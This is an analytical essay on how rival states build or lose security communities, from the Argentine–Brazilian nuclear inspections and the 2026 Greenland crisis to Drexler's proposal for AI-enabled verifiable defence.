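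Argentina's and Brazil's military governments settled their quarrel over the dams in October 1979, and in May 1980 their foreign ministers signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* traces this partly to their shared insistence on a right to advanced nuclear technology. The agreement did not open the secret nuclear plants. But in November 1983, before Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, its last military president told Brazil's president.

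Raúl Alfonsín, an elected civilian, took office in Argentina the next month, and his government later proposed mutual inspections. Brazil, still ruled by a general, proposed that both countries renounce "peaceful" nuclear explosions, meaning bombs for jobs such as digging canals. The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* records that Alfonsín accepted, and that an American official had encouraged Argentina to make a similar promise. The two countries did not give up such explosions by treaty until 1991.

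Progress sped up after 1985, when José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in 21 years. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), Alfonsín asked to visit Itaipú at their first meeting and invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. Sarney went there in 1987. Later that year he wrote to Alfonsín before announcing that Brazil could enrich uranium too, and in April 1988 he showed Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's pilot enrichment plant at Aramar. The Wilson Center notes that the two presidents used the Aramar visit to turn a joint working group into a permanent committee, which met every 120 days in alternate countries. In November 1988 they visited Ezeiza, where Argentina was working on extracting plutonium from used fuel.

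In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, threw a shovelful of lime into the shaft at Cachimbo to show that Brazil had closed it. On 18 July 1991 Collor and the Argentine president, Carlos Menem, signed the agreement that created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (MercoPress 2016). Under the agreement, each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

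This process began under generals, but democracy probably explains why Argentina and Brazil went as far as opening their secret plants. Alfonsín and Sarney had both taken over from military governments, and Alfonsín faced several military revolts. Ending the rivalry weakened the officers' case for money and influence.

The effect of the economic crisis of the 1980s is harder to assess. A shortage of money gave both countries a reason to give up expensive nuclear projects, but it also made giving them up weaker evidence of peaceful aims, since a greedy government without money might have done the same. A crisis also does not always make governments peaceful, as Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 while its economy was shrinking. Letting in the other side's inspectors was better evidence of peaceful aims than cutting a budget, because it would have made any later attempt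 to build a bomb much harder to hide.

Trade between Argentina and Brazil took off only with Mercosur, which fits Kupchan's view that economic integration follows political reconciliation. But their presidents had signed a programme of economic integration in 1986, so the hope of trade may have encouraged them earlier.

The lack of an acute threat may have mattered most. After 1979 Argentina and Brazil had no serious territorial dispute, and neither had a bomb. If one had cheated, the other would have had years to restart its own programme. In Kydd's terms, cooperating while the other side defected (CD) was only mildly bad, so neither government needed to be very sure of the other. Argentina also had more pressing enemies. It had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978, and it later lost a war to Britain. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can build trust through visits and inspections,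 but weaker evidence that they could do so if each could destroy the other within an hour.

### Faked concessions and new leaders

A greedy state can exploit this process, as Hitler did with Poland. In January 1934 he signed a ten-year non-aggression pact with Poland, although most Germans wanted back the land it had gained after the First World War. The pact looked like a major concession, but Germany was too weak to fight then, and the pact made Poland less likely to act with France while he rearmed. He renounced it in April 1939 and invaded in September. A greedy state will give up more to win trust when the prize is larger, so a concession big enough to show good faith in a fishing dispute may not be enough when control of a continent is at stake. Concessions that would make a later attack harder, such as destroying weapons or admitting inspectors, are more difficult to fake than promises.

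Even an honest signal goes out of date, because an election or a coup can change a state's aims, which Kydd's calculations treat as fixed. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a peaceful rival turns greedy. Without new evidence, the government's confidence falls below 80 per cent in the third year. It would fall faster if power or intentions were changing quickly, as they might during a race to build advanced AI.

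Regular inspections help because they keep supplying new evidence, whoever is in office. Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro and Argentina's Alberto Fernández publicly insulted each other while both were president, between 2019 and 2022, but neither pulled his country out of ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency.

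## Can a security community come apart?

Few security communities have anything like the nuclear inspections between Argentina and Brazil. Their members mostly rely on a habit of expecting each other's new governments to behave like the old ones. In January 2026 Denmark could no longer expect this of the United States, and it sent soldiers to Greenland with orders to fight if the Americans invaded.

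### Theories of decay

Karl Deutsch's team wrote more about the break-up of amalgamated communities than of pluralistic ones. The warning signs it listed included heavy military burdens, long economic stagnation, a closed ruling class, delayed reforms and a once-dominant group that could not accept losing its position. Its only example of a failed pluralistic community, Austria and Prussia, was too doubtful to generalise from. Adler and Barnett added that the forces that build a community, such as economic change and migration, can also break it up.

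Simon Koschut, a German political scientist, offered a fuller theory in *Normative Change and Security Community Disintegration* (2016). He traces disintegration to norms, the shared rules about what members may do to each other. In his account, a member's leaders begin to question a rule that the others take for granted. The community breaks down if the others cannot bring them back to the rule, or start to copy them. Harald Müller had raised a similar worry about the Atlantic alliance in 2006, after its members split over the invasion of Iraq.

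Norms are hard to separate from power, however. A government may drop a rule because its country has become too strong for others to punish, and from outside this looks much like a change of values. A rule may also survive among voters and officials after the head of government has abandoned it.

### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet to settle Europe's disputes, and they admitted France in 1818. By custom, none of the five took territory in Europe without the others' consent, and none humiliated another in public. When the Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king in 1830, a conference in London made Belgium a neutral state. King Louis-Philippe of France turned down the Belgian throne on his son's behalf rather than alarm Britain. No two of the five fought each other for almost forty years.

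Kupchan counts the Concert of Europe as a security community until the revolutions of 1848, which toppled Louis-Philippe and drove out Metternich, the Austrian chancellor who had done most to run the system. In Kupchan's account, rulers who felt insecure at home then wanted successes abroad, and nationalist publics disliked restraint. Louis-Napoleon, whom the French elected president that December, had his own reason to undo the settlement of 1815, because the victors had designed it against his uncle Napoleon.

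In July 1853 Tsar Nicholas I sent troops into Ottoman provinces that are now part of Romania, to make the sultan accept him as protector of Orthodox Christians. He thought Britain would come to terms, and he counted on Austria, whose emperor he had saved from a Hungarian revolt four years earlier. Instead, Britain and France declared war on him in March 1854, and Austria threatened to join them. The Crimean War killed at least half a million people, mostly through disease. France fought Austria in 1859, Prussia fought Austria in 1866, and France fought Prussia in 1870.

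The Concert is weak evidence that a true security community can collapse, because its members had never stopped preparing for war with each other. In 1818, the other four secretly renewed their alliance against France even as they welcomed it. They had managed their security dilemma without dissolving it. The tsar's mistake is a more useful warning. Restraint had lasted so long that he kept counting on it after the people who had practised it were gone.

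### How Britain and the United States recovered from Suez

In October 1956 Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal Company. They hid the plan from the United States. President Eisenhower was furious and forced Britain to stop by refusing to support the pound, which investors were selling heavily. American warships shadowed the British fleet, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, recalled telling the secretary of state that the navy could stop the British only by firing on them.

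Janice Bially Mattern argues in *Ordering International Politics* (2005) that shared identity cannot explain why the quarrel didn't get worse, as is commonly thought, because that identity had itself broken down. Each government had come to see the other as a liar. She argues that officials rebuilt the relationship through "representational force", which means telling the story of a dispute so that the other side can reject it only by betraying its own idea of itself. For example, if breaking with Britain was portrayed as helping the Soviet Union, Americans who saw themselves as leaders of the free world could hardly choose it. In her view, peace between friends can depend on a kind of nonphysical coercion.

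Eisenhower and the new British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made up in Bermuda in March 1957, and the next year their countries agreed to share nuclear weapons designs. The run on the pound explains why Britain withdrew from Egypt, but not why it then moved closer to the country that had humiliated it. France, which had retreated from the same war, concluded that it could not rely on the Americans and pressed ahead with its own bomb. Mattern's theory may explain the difference between Britain and France no better than Britain's wish for American nuclear technology does. Her theory is also hard to test, because almost any persuasive speech could count as representational force. But she is right that the friendship between Britain and the United States did not repair itself. That friendship also had less to recover from than Denmark's did, because neither side had threatened to take the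 other's land.

### Thailand and Cambodia

Amitav Acharya's *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001) made the best-known case that a security community could form outside the West. It described ASEAN as a security community at an early stage, whose members had learned not to use force against each other, to stay out of each other's domestic affairs and to consult until all could accept the result. Few of them were democracies, yet they had fought no war among themselves since founding the association in 1967. Acharya warned that ASEAN's expansion, which brought in Cambodia in 1999, would strain these habits.

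Thailand and Cambodia disagree about a border that French surveyors mapped in the colonial period, and their soldiers clashed near the temple of Preah Vihear between 2008 and 2011. In May 2025 a Cambodian soldier died in a new clash. The Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, called Cambodia's former leader, Hun Sen, to ease tensions, and during the call she criticised a Thai general. Hun Sen's side leaked the call, and a Thai court removed her from office in August.

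The Thai and Cambodian armies fought for five days from 24 July. Thai jets bombed Cambodian positions and Cambodia fired rockets into Thailand. The fighting killed more than forty people and drove about 300,000 from their homes. Malaysia, which held ASEAN's chair, hosted ceasefire talks, but only after Donald Trump had said he would make no trade deal with either country while they fought. In October, with Trump looking on, the two prime ministers signed a declaration in Kuala Lumpur that provided for ASEAN observers. Thailand suspended it in November after a mine injured Thai soldiers. Fighting resumed on 8 December and killed about a hundred more people before a second ceasefire on 27 December, which left the armies where they stood, with Thai soldiers on land that Cambodia claims.

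Acharya never called ASEAN a mature security community, so one border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia does not refute him. Both governments accepted a fellow member as host for talks, and no other member armed either side. But the habits he described did not stop the fighting, and an American economic threat did more than ASEAN's procedures to halt it in July. ASEAN's 1976 treaty provides for a High Council to settle disputes, but members have never used it.

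ASEAN makes more sense as pairs of states at different stages of forming a security community. Indonesia and Malaysia fought an undeclared war in the 1960s, but in 2002 Indonesia accepted a ruling by the International Court of Justice that gave two disputed islands to Malaysia. Thailand and Cambodia had not reached that stage, so their fighting was the return of an old rivalry, not the decay of a community.

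### Denmark prepares to fight its ally

Relations between Denmark and the United States are harder to reconcile with the view that security communities last. Denmark had joined the American-led wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and ArcticToday's *Danish intelligence recasts U.S. as security challenge in seismic shift* quotes an analyst who says it was "perhaps the most pro-American European country". Trump first proposed buying Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory, in 2019. In March 2025 he told Congress that the United States would get it "one way or the other". That December, Danish military intelligence wrote that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies.

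On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The next day Trump told reporters that he would turn to Greenland in about two months. On 6 January his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that using the military was "always an option". The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said an attack would end NATO, and the Lowy Institute (2026) reported that Mitch McConnell, the former Senate Republican leader, thought it would "incinerate" the alliance.

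Rynning (2026), in *Professor Sten Rynning Answers a Range of Questions About Greenland*, writes that the Danish government concluded from secret intelligence that some sort of American military mission was about to begin. It sent troops first and called the deployment an exercise, Arctic Endurance. At Denmark's request, French, German, Norwegian and Swedish soldiers came too. In March, DR, the Danish public broadcaster, reported that the exercise was a cover. Nova (2026), a Bulgarian broadcaster, relays DR's report that the Danes had brought blood for the wounded and explosives to destroy the runways at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq. DR relied on twelve unnamed sources, but its reporters had also seen an operations order dated 13 January, according to Fox News' *Denmark secretly prepared to blow up Greenland's runways to stop U.S. aircraft*.

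The Danes did not expect to win. A Danish defence source told DR that they aimed to make Greenland harder to take, so that the Americans would have to commit a hostile act to get it. Rynning adds that this removed any hope of a quick, bloodless operation like the one in Caracas. Western governments had used the same method against the Soviet Union by keeping garrisons in West Berlin that were too small to hold the city.

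On 17 January Trump announced an extra 10 per cent tariff from 1 February on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries (RANE, *Trump's Greenland Tariff Threat Escalates Transatlantic Tensions*, 2026). All eight had sent at least a few people to Greenland. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that he meant the tariffs to last until Greenland came under American control, and that he suggested leaving NATO. The Europeans prepared to retaliate against American imports. In Davos on 21 January, Trump said he would not use force, announced a "framework" for a deal with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and dropped the tariffs.

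Nobody outside the White House knows what changed his mind. The soldiers in Greenland, a sharp fall in American share prices, the European threat to retaliate and the objections of Republican senators all came within about a week of each other.

The Greenland crisis was not a security dilemma in the usual sense, because the United States did not fear the Danish army. Trump said that Denmark was too weak to keep Russia and China out. If he meant it, the United States resembled Glaser's security-seeking state, which wants a neighbour's land for its own protection. If he wanted the minerals or the prestige, it resembled a greedy state. Either way, Danish planners had to prepare for an American invasion.

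### What the three governments signed

American negotiators at first wanted to remove every limit on the US military presence in Greenland, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026). The 1951 defence agreement, as amended in 2004, required the United States to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes. There was also talk of turning the bases into sovereign American territory. Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) recommended the simpler step of confirming that the existing rights were permanent and would pass to Greenland if it became independent.

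The agreement that Trump, Frederiksen and the Greenlandic prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed in New York on 22 September 2026 is close to that recommendation. The main terms below come from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* and from ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026):

- **Sovereignty.** The parties reaffirm "the sovereignty and territorial integrity of the Kingdom of Denmark" and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination.
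- **Bases.** The United States may expand Pituffik, its one active base, and open two more at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig on terms to be agreed.
- **Access.** American forces gain wide freedom of movement, including under the sea, and may use Greenland for the planned Golden Dome missile defence.
- **Outsiders.** No state outside NATO may build military installations in Greenland or keep forces there.
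- **Duration.** The agreement has no end date. An independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations.

The Korea Times' *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?* (2026) adds that investors from outside the European Union, NATO and its partner countries may not control sensitive sectors, and that Greenland will do the screening. Amendments need the consent of all three parties. The parties can also agree to waive the ban on outside forces, according to a translation of the text by Vesti (2026), a Bulgarian news site.

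Denmark and the United States could easily fall out over any further bases. Under Article IV the United States "may establish additional defense areas in Greenland", but the details depend on "mutual agreement" in a joint committee. If the committee cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, with no further step provided. Danish lawyers can read this as giving Denmark a veto, while American lawyers can read it as letting Denmark only delay a base. Trump has already described the agreement more broadly than its text supports. Mint's *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement* quotes him telling the United Nations that the agreement gave his country "permanent control over security and all other needs" in Greenland.

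Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November (ABC News, *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US*, 2026), and the Danish parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to 0. CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers* explains that the agreement does not need a US Senate vote and takes effect once Denmark and Greenland send a diplomatic note. It was not yet in force on the day of the Danish vote. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site drawing on the *Guardian*, reports that the Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, was still waiting for Trump to notify Congress. Rasmussen also said that trust in the United States had suffered and would take a lot of work to restore, and that Washington had not yet sent any plans for new bases.

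### Canada plans for an invasion again

Trump has also said repeatedly that Canada should become the 51st American state. He threatened only economic pressure, but Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, told business leaders in February 2025 that the wish to absorb Canada was "a real thing". The governing Liberals had been far behind in the polls but won the April election under Mark Carney, who campaigned against Trump's demands. In a Pew survey that spring, 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, far more than named China or Russia. More than half also named it as Canada's most important ally.

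Carney raised defence spending to NATO's old target of 2 per cent of GDP years ahead of schedule, but concerns about Russia and the Arctic could explain that by themselves. His policy on suppliers is better evidence of how Canada now sees the United States. He objected that about three-quarters of Canada's spending on military equipment went to American firms, ordered a review of the purchase of 88 American F-35 fighters, and took Canada into the European Union's joint arms-buying scheme.

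In January 2026 the *Globe and Mail* reported that the Canadian armed forces had modelled an American invasion. The officers assumed that the Americans would overrun Canada's main positions within days, and that Canadians would fight on with ambushes and drones, much as Afghans had fought the Soviet army. Officials called the model a conceptual exercise, not a plan, and thought an invasion unlikely.

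This resembles Colonel Brown's scheme of the 1920s on paper. But many Canadians laughed off the American generals' testimony in 1935, whereas in 2026 politicians and the public were more worried than the officers. Even so, Canada has not fortified the border or moved troops towards it, and the two countries still jointly run NORAD, their air defence command. Joint institutions can outlast trust between leaders, so they give little early warning that a security community is decaying.

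### Did the community hold?

The hopeful reading rests on how the Greenland dispute ended. The stronger side gave up its demand for the land, the weaker side granted military access, which it had never much opposed, and two parliaments approved the result with no votes against. According to Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio hails US-Greenland deal as Denmark's parliament approves it*, Nielsen hoped it would bring calm after a period in which many Greenlanders had worried about the island's future. There is a precedent in the Alaska boundary dispute of 1903, when Theodore Roosevelt sent troops to Alaska, but Canadians and Americans grew closer afterwards. American voters also still opposed fighting allies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that January, only 4 per cent of Americans thought it a good idea to take Greenland by force.

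But the existence of a treaty does not rule out that force played a part in reaching it. Tabatabai and Drennan (2026), in *The Greenland Test*, write that Trump "got much of what he wanted, short of sovereignty", and warn that the United States may find itself increasingly alone in a crisis. European Leadership Network's *Greenland was not an anomaly* treats the affair as part of a wider approach to foreign policy, which would make a repeat likely. Rynning, however, notes that the 1951 agreement already let the United States expand its presence after consulting, so the threats were unnecessary. The promise about sovereignty was not new either. In a 1941 statement reproduced by ibiblio, the American government announced an agreement on Greenland and declared that its policy was to defend Denmark's sovereignty over the island. Trump's advisers have little reason to try again if they agree with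 Rynning, but good reason if they believe the threats worked.

The security community between Denmark and the United States failed by Deutsch's definition, because in January 2026 the Danish government expected violence from its ally and prepared for it. The agreement cannot undo this, just as the 1979 peace treaty did not turn Egypt and Israel into a security community. Fear of American retaliation and of Danish explosives now plays some part in the relationship, as it did not before, so the security dilemma has moved from dissolved towards managed.

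The failure did not spread to the rest of the community. Swedish and German soldiers came to help defend Danish territory, although Denmark had fought both peoples in the nineteenth century. The American public also kept the norm that its president ignored, which does not fit Koschut's theory well. One leader who controls the armed forces is enough to make a country's allies afraid, even if the country's values have not changed.

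The two readings lead to different expectations for the next few years.

| What to watch | If the community held | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Further American bases | Washington takes its proposals to the joint committee and accepts a refusal | Washington treats the 90 days as a formality, or threatens tariffs again |
| Danish planning | Denmark drops its plans to destroy the runways | Denmark keeps them, and Europeans go on exercising in Greenland without Americans |
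| Arms purchases | Denmark and Canada buy on price and quality | They pay extra to avoid depending on American suppliers |
| Greenlandic independence | Americans leave it to Greenlanders and Danes | Americans court the separatists and see a referendum as a new opening |
| The next president | Allies relax once the claims stop | Allies keep hedging, because a later president could revive the claims |

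The most likely first dispute is over an additional American base that Greenland does not want. If the American government accepted a refusal, that would be better evidence for Denmark than the preamble that the United States no longer wants the island, because a government that still wanted it would find a refusal harder to accept.

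## Why might advanced AI make such a community easier to build?

Denmark could never have stopped an American invasion, so its safety depended on what each American president wanted. Eric Drexler, an engineer and former research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks advanced AI could make countries less dependent on each other's good intentions. AI systems that did most design, research and manufacturing could make everyone so rich that a larger share of the wealth would not be worth a war. They could also let each country build strong defences and prove to its rivals that these were purely defensive.

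### A thousandfold richer world

Drexler (2018), in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, started from two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that each can gain only at the other's expense. Ordinary growth does little to change this. At 3.5 per cent a year, roughly the usual rate for the world economy, output takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Drexler asked what would happen if governments could foresee thousandfold growth within the period they plan for.

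He measures value on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of a country's resources is worth the same to it. The table applies this to two countries that start out equal. Each figure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a country's final resources to its starting resources, so 0 means no change.

| | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Country takes 10% | −1.20 | 5.30 |
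| Country takes 50% | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Country takes 90% | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Gap between 50% and 90% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A country that starts with half of the total wealth and ends up with a tenth is much poorer if the total grows 1.5-fold, so it has strong reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same country is 200 times richer. The temptation to take more also looks smaller when growth is larger. A 90 per cent share is worth 2.4 times as much as an equal share with 1.5-fold growth, but only 1.09 times as much with thousandfold growth.

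The gap between the two shares stays at 0.59, however, because 90 per cent is always 1.8 times 50 per cent. On this scale, a country that could safely take the larger share would gain as much from it in the rich world as in the poor one.

Drexler replies, in a 2024 article of the same name, that people judge outcomes from where they now stand. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about rising to $200,000, but much less about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, even though the logarithmic scale treats the two differences as equal. This is plausible for a single decision made before the growth arrives, but Drexler concedes that a series of small decisions is different. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings, so a government that reconsidered its policy after each one would face the old temptation about ten times.

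His 2018 argument that "greed brings risk" works better, and it does not depend on people judging outcomes against what they have now. Suppose that a failed attempt to take 90 per cent starts a war that destroys all the growth and leaves the country back where it started. The attempt is then better than an equal split if its chance of success is above 41 per cent with 1.5-fold growth, or above 92 per cent with thousandfold growth. But if failure only means ending up with 10 per cent, the threshold is 73 per cent in both cases. Abundance therefore discourages a grab for more to the extent that the fight could destroy the growth. A nuclear war would do that, but a quick victory by cyberattack might not.

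### Things that growth cannot multiply

Even thousandfold economic growth would not increase the supply of some goods that states compete for. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2026) revisits the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of positional goods, whose supply is fixed or nearly so. Territory with historical meaning, such as Taiwan, is one example, and being the world's leading power is another.

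Drexler thinks growth could make everyone richer without changing who is richer than whom. In his example, billionaires build starships and the poor own orbital spacecraft. He is less hopeful about the wish for power over other people, which he called "problematic" in 2024. The historical evidence on whether growth weakens territorial claims is mixed. The West German boom of the 1950s weakened the party that represented Germans expelled from the east, but China still claims Taiwan even though its economy has grown more than tenfold since 1990.

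A rival's wealth is also frightening because it can pay for a larger army, which was Mearsheimer's objection to the idea that shared gains bring peace. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his recent articles, Drexler accepts that abundance weakens the motive for war but does not make anyone secure, so security would have to come from defence.

### Defences that a rival can check

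Drexler (2025) claims in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI could move states from the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds to the safest, where defence is easier than attack and offensive forces can be told apart from defensive ones.

Jervis thought the offence-defence balance came mostly from geography and the technology of the day. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, thinks states could choose the balance by deciding what to build. He calls the idea of "defence-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states build attacking and defending forces on a similar scale. If two countries agreed to build nine interceptors for every missile, defence would win even if it took five interceptors to stop one missile. He expects AI-run industry to make such a change possible within years, or perhaps months.

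Each country's safety would then depend on the other keeping to the ratio. Drexler sees an advantage in the factories and skills of an arms race carrying over to defence, since arms makers would have less to lose. But either country could switch its factories back to offensive weapons, so each would need to watch the other's closely.

Inspectors often have to see more than the owner wants to show. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that settle in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag holds no explosives without revealing anything else in it. A customer who proves her age with a driving licence, however, also has to show her name and address.

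Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. Suppose two governments each want to be sure that the other's interceptors cannot hit ground targets.

| Part | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | A computer analyses the design files, and no inspector reads them |
| Output privacy | The answer is only yes or no, so inspectors cannot work out the interceptor's weak points |
| Input verification | The files describe the interceptors that are really on the launchers |
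| Output verification | Inspectors can confirm that the computer ran the agreed analysis |
| Flow governance | Neither government can change the question alone |

Software can do much of this, but verifying inputs also takes work on the ground. Cryptography can prove that nobody has altered a file, but someone still has to compare the file with the weapon. The verifiers also need oversight. Citizens can sometimes rely on a court or an auditor for that, but two great powers have no third party above them.

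*Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) suggests that an agreement could also limit how many questions each side may ask, or delay the answers until they have lost their tactical value. An AI system could search a country's raw data inside a sealed facility and report only signs of the threats named in the agreement. As precedents, Drexler notes that the superpowers inspected each other's missile sites and left their silos visible to satellites. He also mentions surveillance flights, but the Open Skies Treaty that allowed them dates from 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

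### Drexler's payoffs

Drexler sets out the choice between two great powers as a game. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks defensive stability** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | Uncertain for both, anywhere up to ±100 |

The small difference between 95 and 100 comes from the abundance argument. It is close to the difference in the thousandfold case above, where an equal share is worth 92 per cent as much as the larger one.

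Drexler writes that well-informed states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. Under his payoffs, cooperation depends heavily on that confidence. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination, so seeking domination is still A's best reply in a single round. If B seeks domination, A does better to race than to cooperate and lose 100, unless it is bound to lose the race. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the temptation to defect is small.

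Verification can remove that temptation. Suppose the other side detects a bid for domination and answers it in time with probability *d*, and that an answered bid leaves both sides with 0. The bid then yields 100 × (1 − *d*) on average. Cooperation yields 95, so it is the better choice once *d* exceeds 5 per cent.

That figure assumes A is certain that B will cooperate. If A puts the chance at *p* and counts a race as worth 0, it should cooperate when *p* is greater than 100 × (1 − *d*) / 95. A must be 53 per cent sure of B if inspectors would catch half of all bids, but only 11 per cent sure if they would catch nine in ten. This drop in the trust required is the strongest argument for Drexler's claim that stability could rest on "verifiable capabilities rather than trust".

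The result depends on how much a government values winning. Drexler admits in a footnote that the small gap he assumes may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering "sacred national soil". If domination were worth 150 to a greedy state instead of 100, the detection rate needed to deter it would rise from 5 to 37 per cent.

It is also hard to say how large *d* would be. Inspectors could probably spot factories turning out thousands of missiles. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting" in a way planes and missiles do not. Drexler (2025) himself, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023.

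Drexler thinks states race mainly because they do not believe mutual defence is possible, much as the British officer of 1903 never considered that both sides might hold off building a railway. He suggests that a government that sees this possibility should press its rival to accept it, mainly by warning of where an arms race leads. If the rival understands the offer and still refuses, Drexler would take that as a sign of hostile aims. But a peaceful government might refuse because it doubted the inspections, so a refusal would be weaker evidence than he suggests.

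### When a shield helps an attacker

A missile shield that offers little protection against a first strike can still protect a country that strikes first. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles and its rival builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of them. In a full attack, 30 would get through, which is enough to deter the rival. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 270 missiles on the ground, the country would have only 30 left to fire back, and three would get through.

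Strong defences can therefore look like a threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for that country to impose its will on every other state. The paper lists defences against weapons of mass destruction among the ways to gain this advantage.

Software and biology raise similar difficulties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools that find software flaws help attackers as well as defenders, and cites a study finding that biology already favours attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while weaker states fall behind and are left exposed.

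Drexler proposes that countries build their defences together and let each other check them. He also expects AI to write software along with mathematical proofs that it works as intended. Such software is a good example of a defence that threatens nobody, because a program without flaws cannot be used to break into another country's. Weapons are a harder case, because a defence made of millions of autonomous interceptors would consist of mobile AI-enabled devices, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that detailed rules for such devices face "severe political challenges" in sensitive fields such as weapons. Rendall and colleagues, who cite Drexler among those who favour steering AI towards defence, conclude that whether and how anyone could do this needs more research.

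Drexler also says little about what the defences would be. He claims that advanced AI, "properly positioned", can thwart anything, and gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and stops anyone from making a pandemic organism. This AI would have to be inside every country's laboratories, including those of rivals, who would have to agree to it. Owen Cotton-Barratt grants in his sympathetic guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, that Drexler says little about many important questions. One commenter on the guide complained that Drexler's summary article was full of unsupported claims.

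### The years in between

Drexler expects verified defence to arrive last. Provably secure software would come first, then structured transparency, which depends on that software, then a great expansion of manufacturing, then the rapid deployment of new kinds of systems, and finally defence on an overwhelming scale. New weapons could appear well before then, and existing defences may also be failing by that time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI will weaken or get around parts of existing defences, and that many planned American systems are decades from delivery.

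Drexler thinks uncertainty will restrain governments in the meantime. Nobody can know how fast AI will advance, what a rival is hiding or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go, so nobody can be confident of winning. Rendall and colleagues think the same uncertainty might instead lead two sides to war, each believing it had a good chance. Who is right depends on whether leaders notice how little they know, and the leaders of 1914 did not.

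The danger may be greatest when the uncertainty ends. Drexler warns that a side that saw it was losing might turn to nuclear weapons, perhaps by exploding one at high altitude off the other's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy the electronics in data centres far inland without killing people directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which a state attacks early to stop a rival whose AI is speeding up its own development. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for now: most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think the risk would be much higher if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

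Drexler proposes a "late pivot" for these years. Governments would go on competing while analysts on both sides worked out plans for verified defence and discussed them unofficially. When the risks became alarming enough, leaders would have a plan ready, and AI would let them carry it out quickly. This requires little of today's politicians, which makes it more realistic than a call for an immediate halt. But it depends on both governments becoming alarmed at about the same time, before either thinks it has won.

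The plan also assumes that people will still control their AI systems when the time comes. Drexler thinks they can, by dividing work among many systems that check one another. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would leave too little time to make advanced AI safe. If they are right, continuing to compete for now could be the most harmful part of the plan.

### Safety without trust

If everything went as Drexler hopes, each country would be safe because it had checked that the others could not attack it successfully. Members of a security community don't rely on such checks because they don't expect one another to attack. Danish planners, for example, do not inspect the Swedish army. Drexler's end state is therefore a managed security dilemma, though a very safe one. If a country in it expelled the inspectors, its neighbours would have good reason to be alarmed at once.

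Verified defence would, however, protect a country from the kind of failure that Denmark suffered. By January 2026, American forces had been able to take Greenland for decades, but the president's aims had changed. Drexler argues that defence could become strong enough for a small country to be safe beside a much richer one. With such defences, Greenland would have had less to fear from any president.

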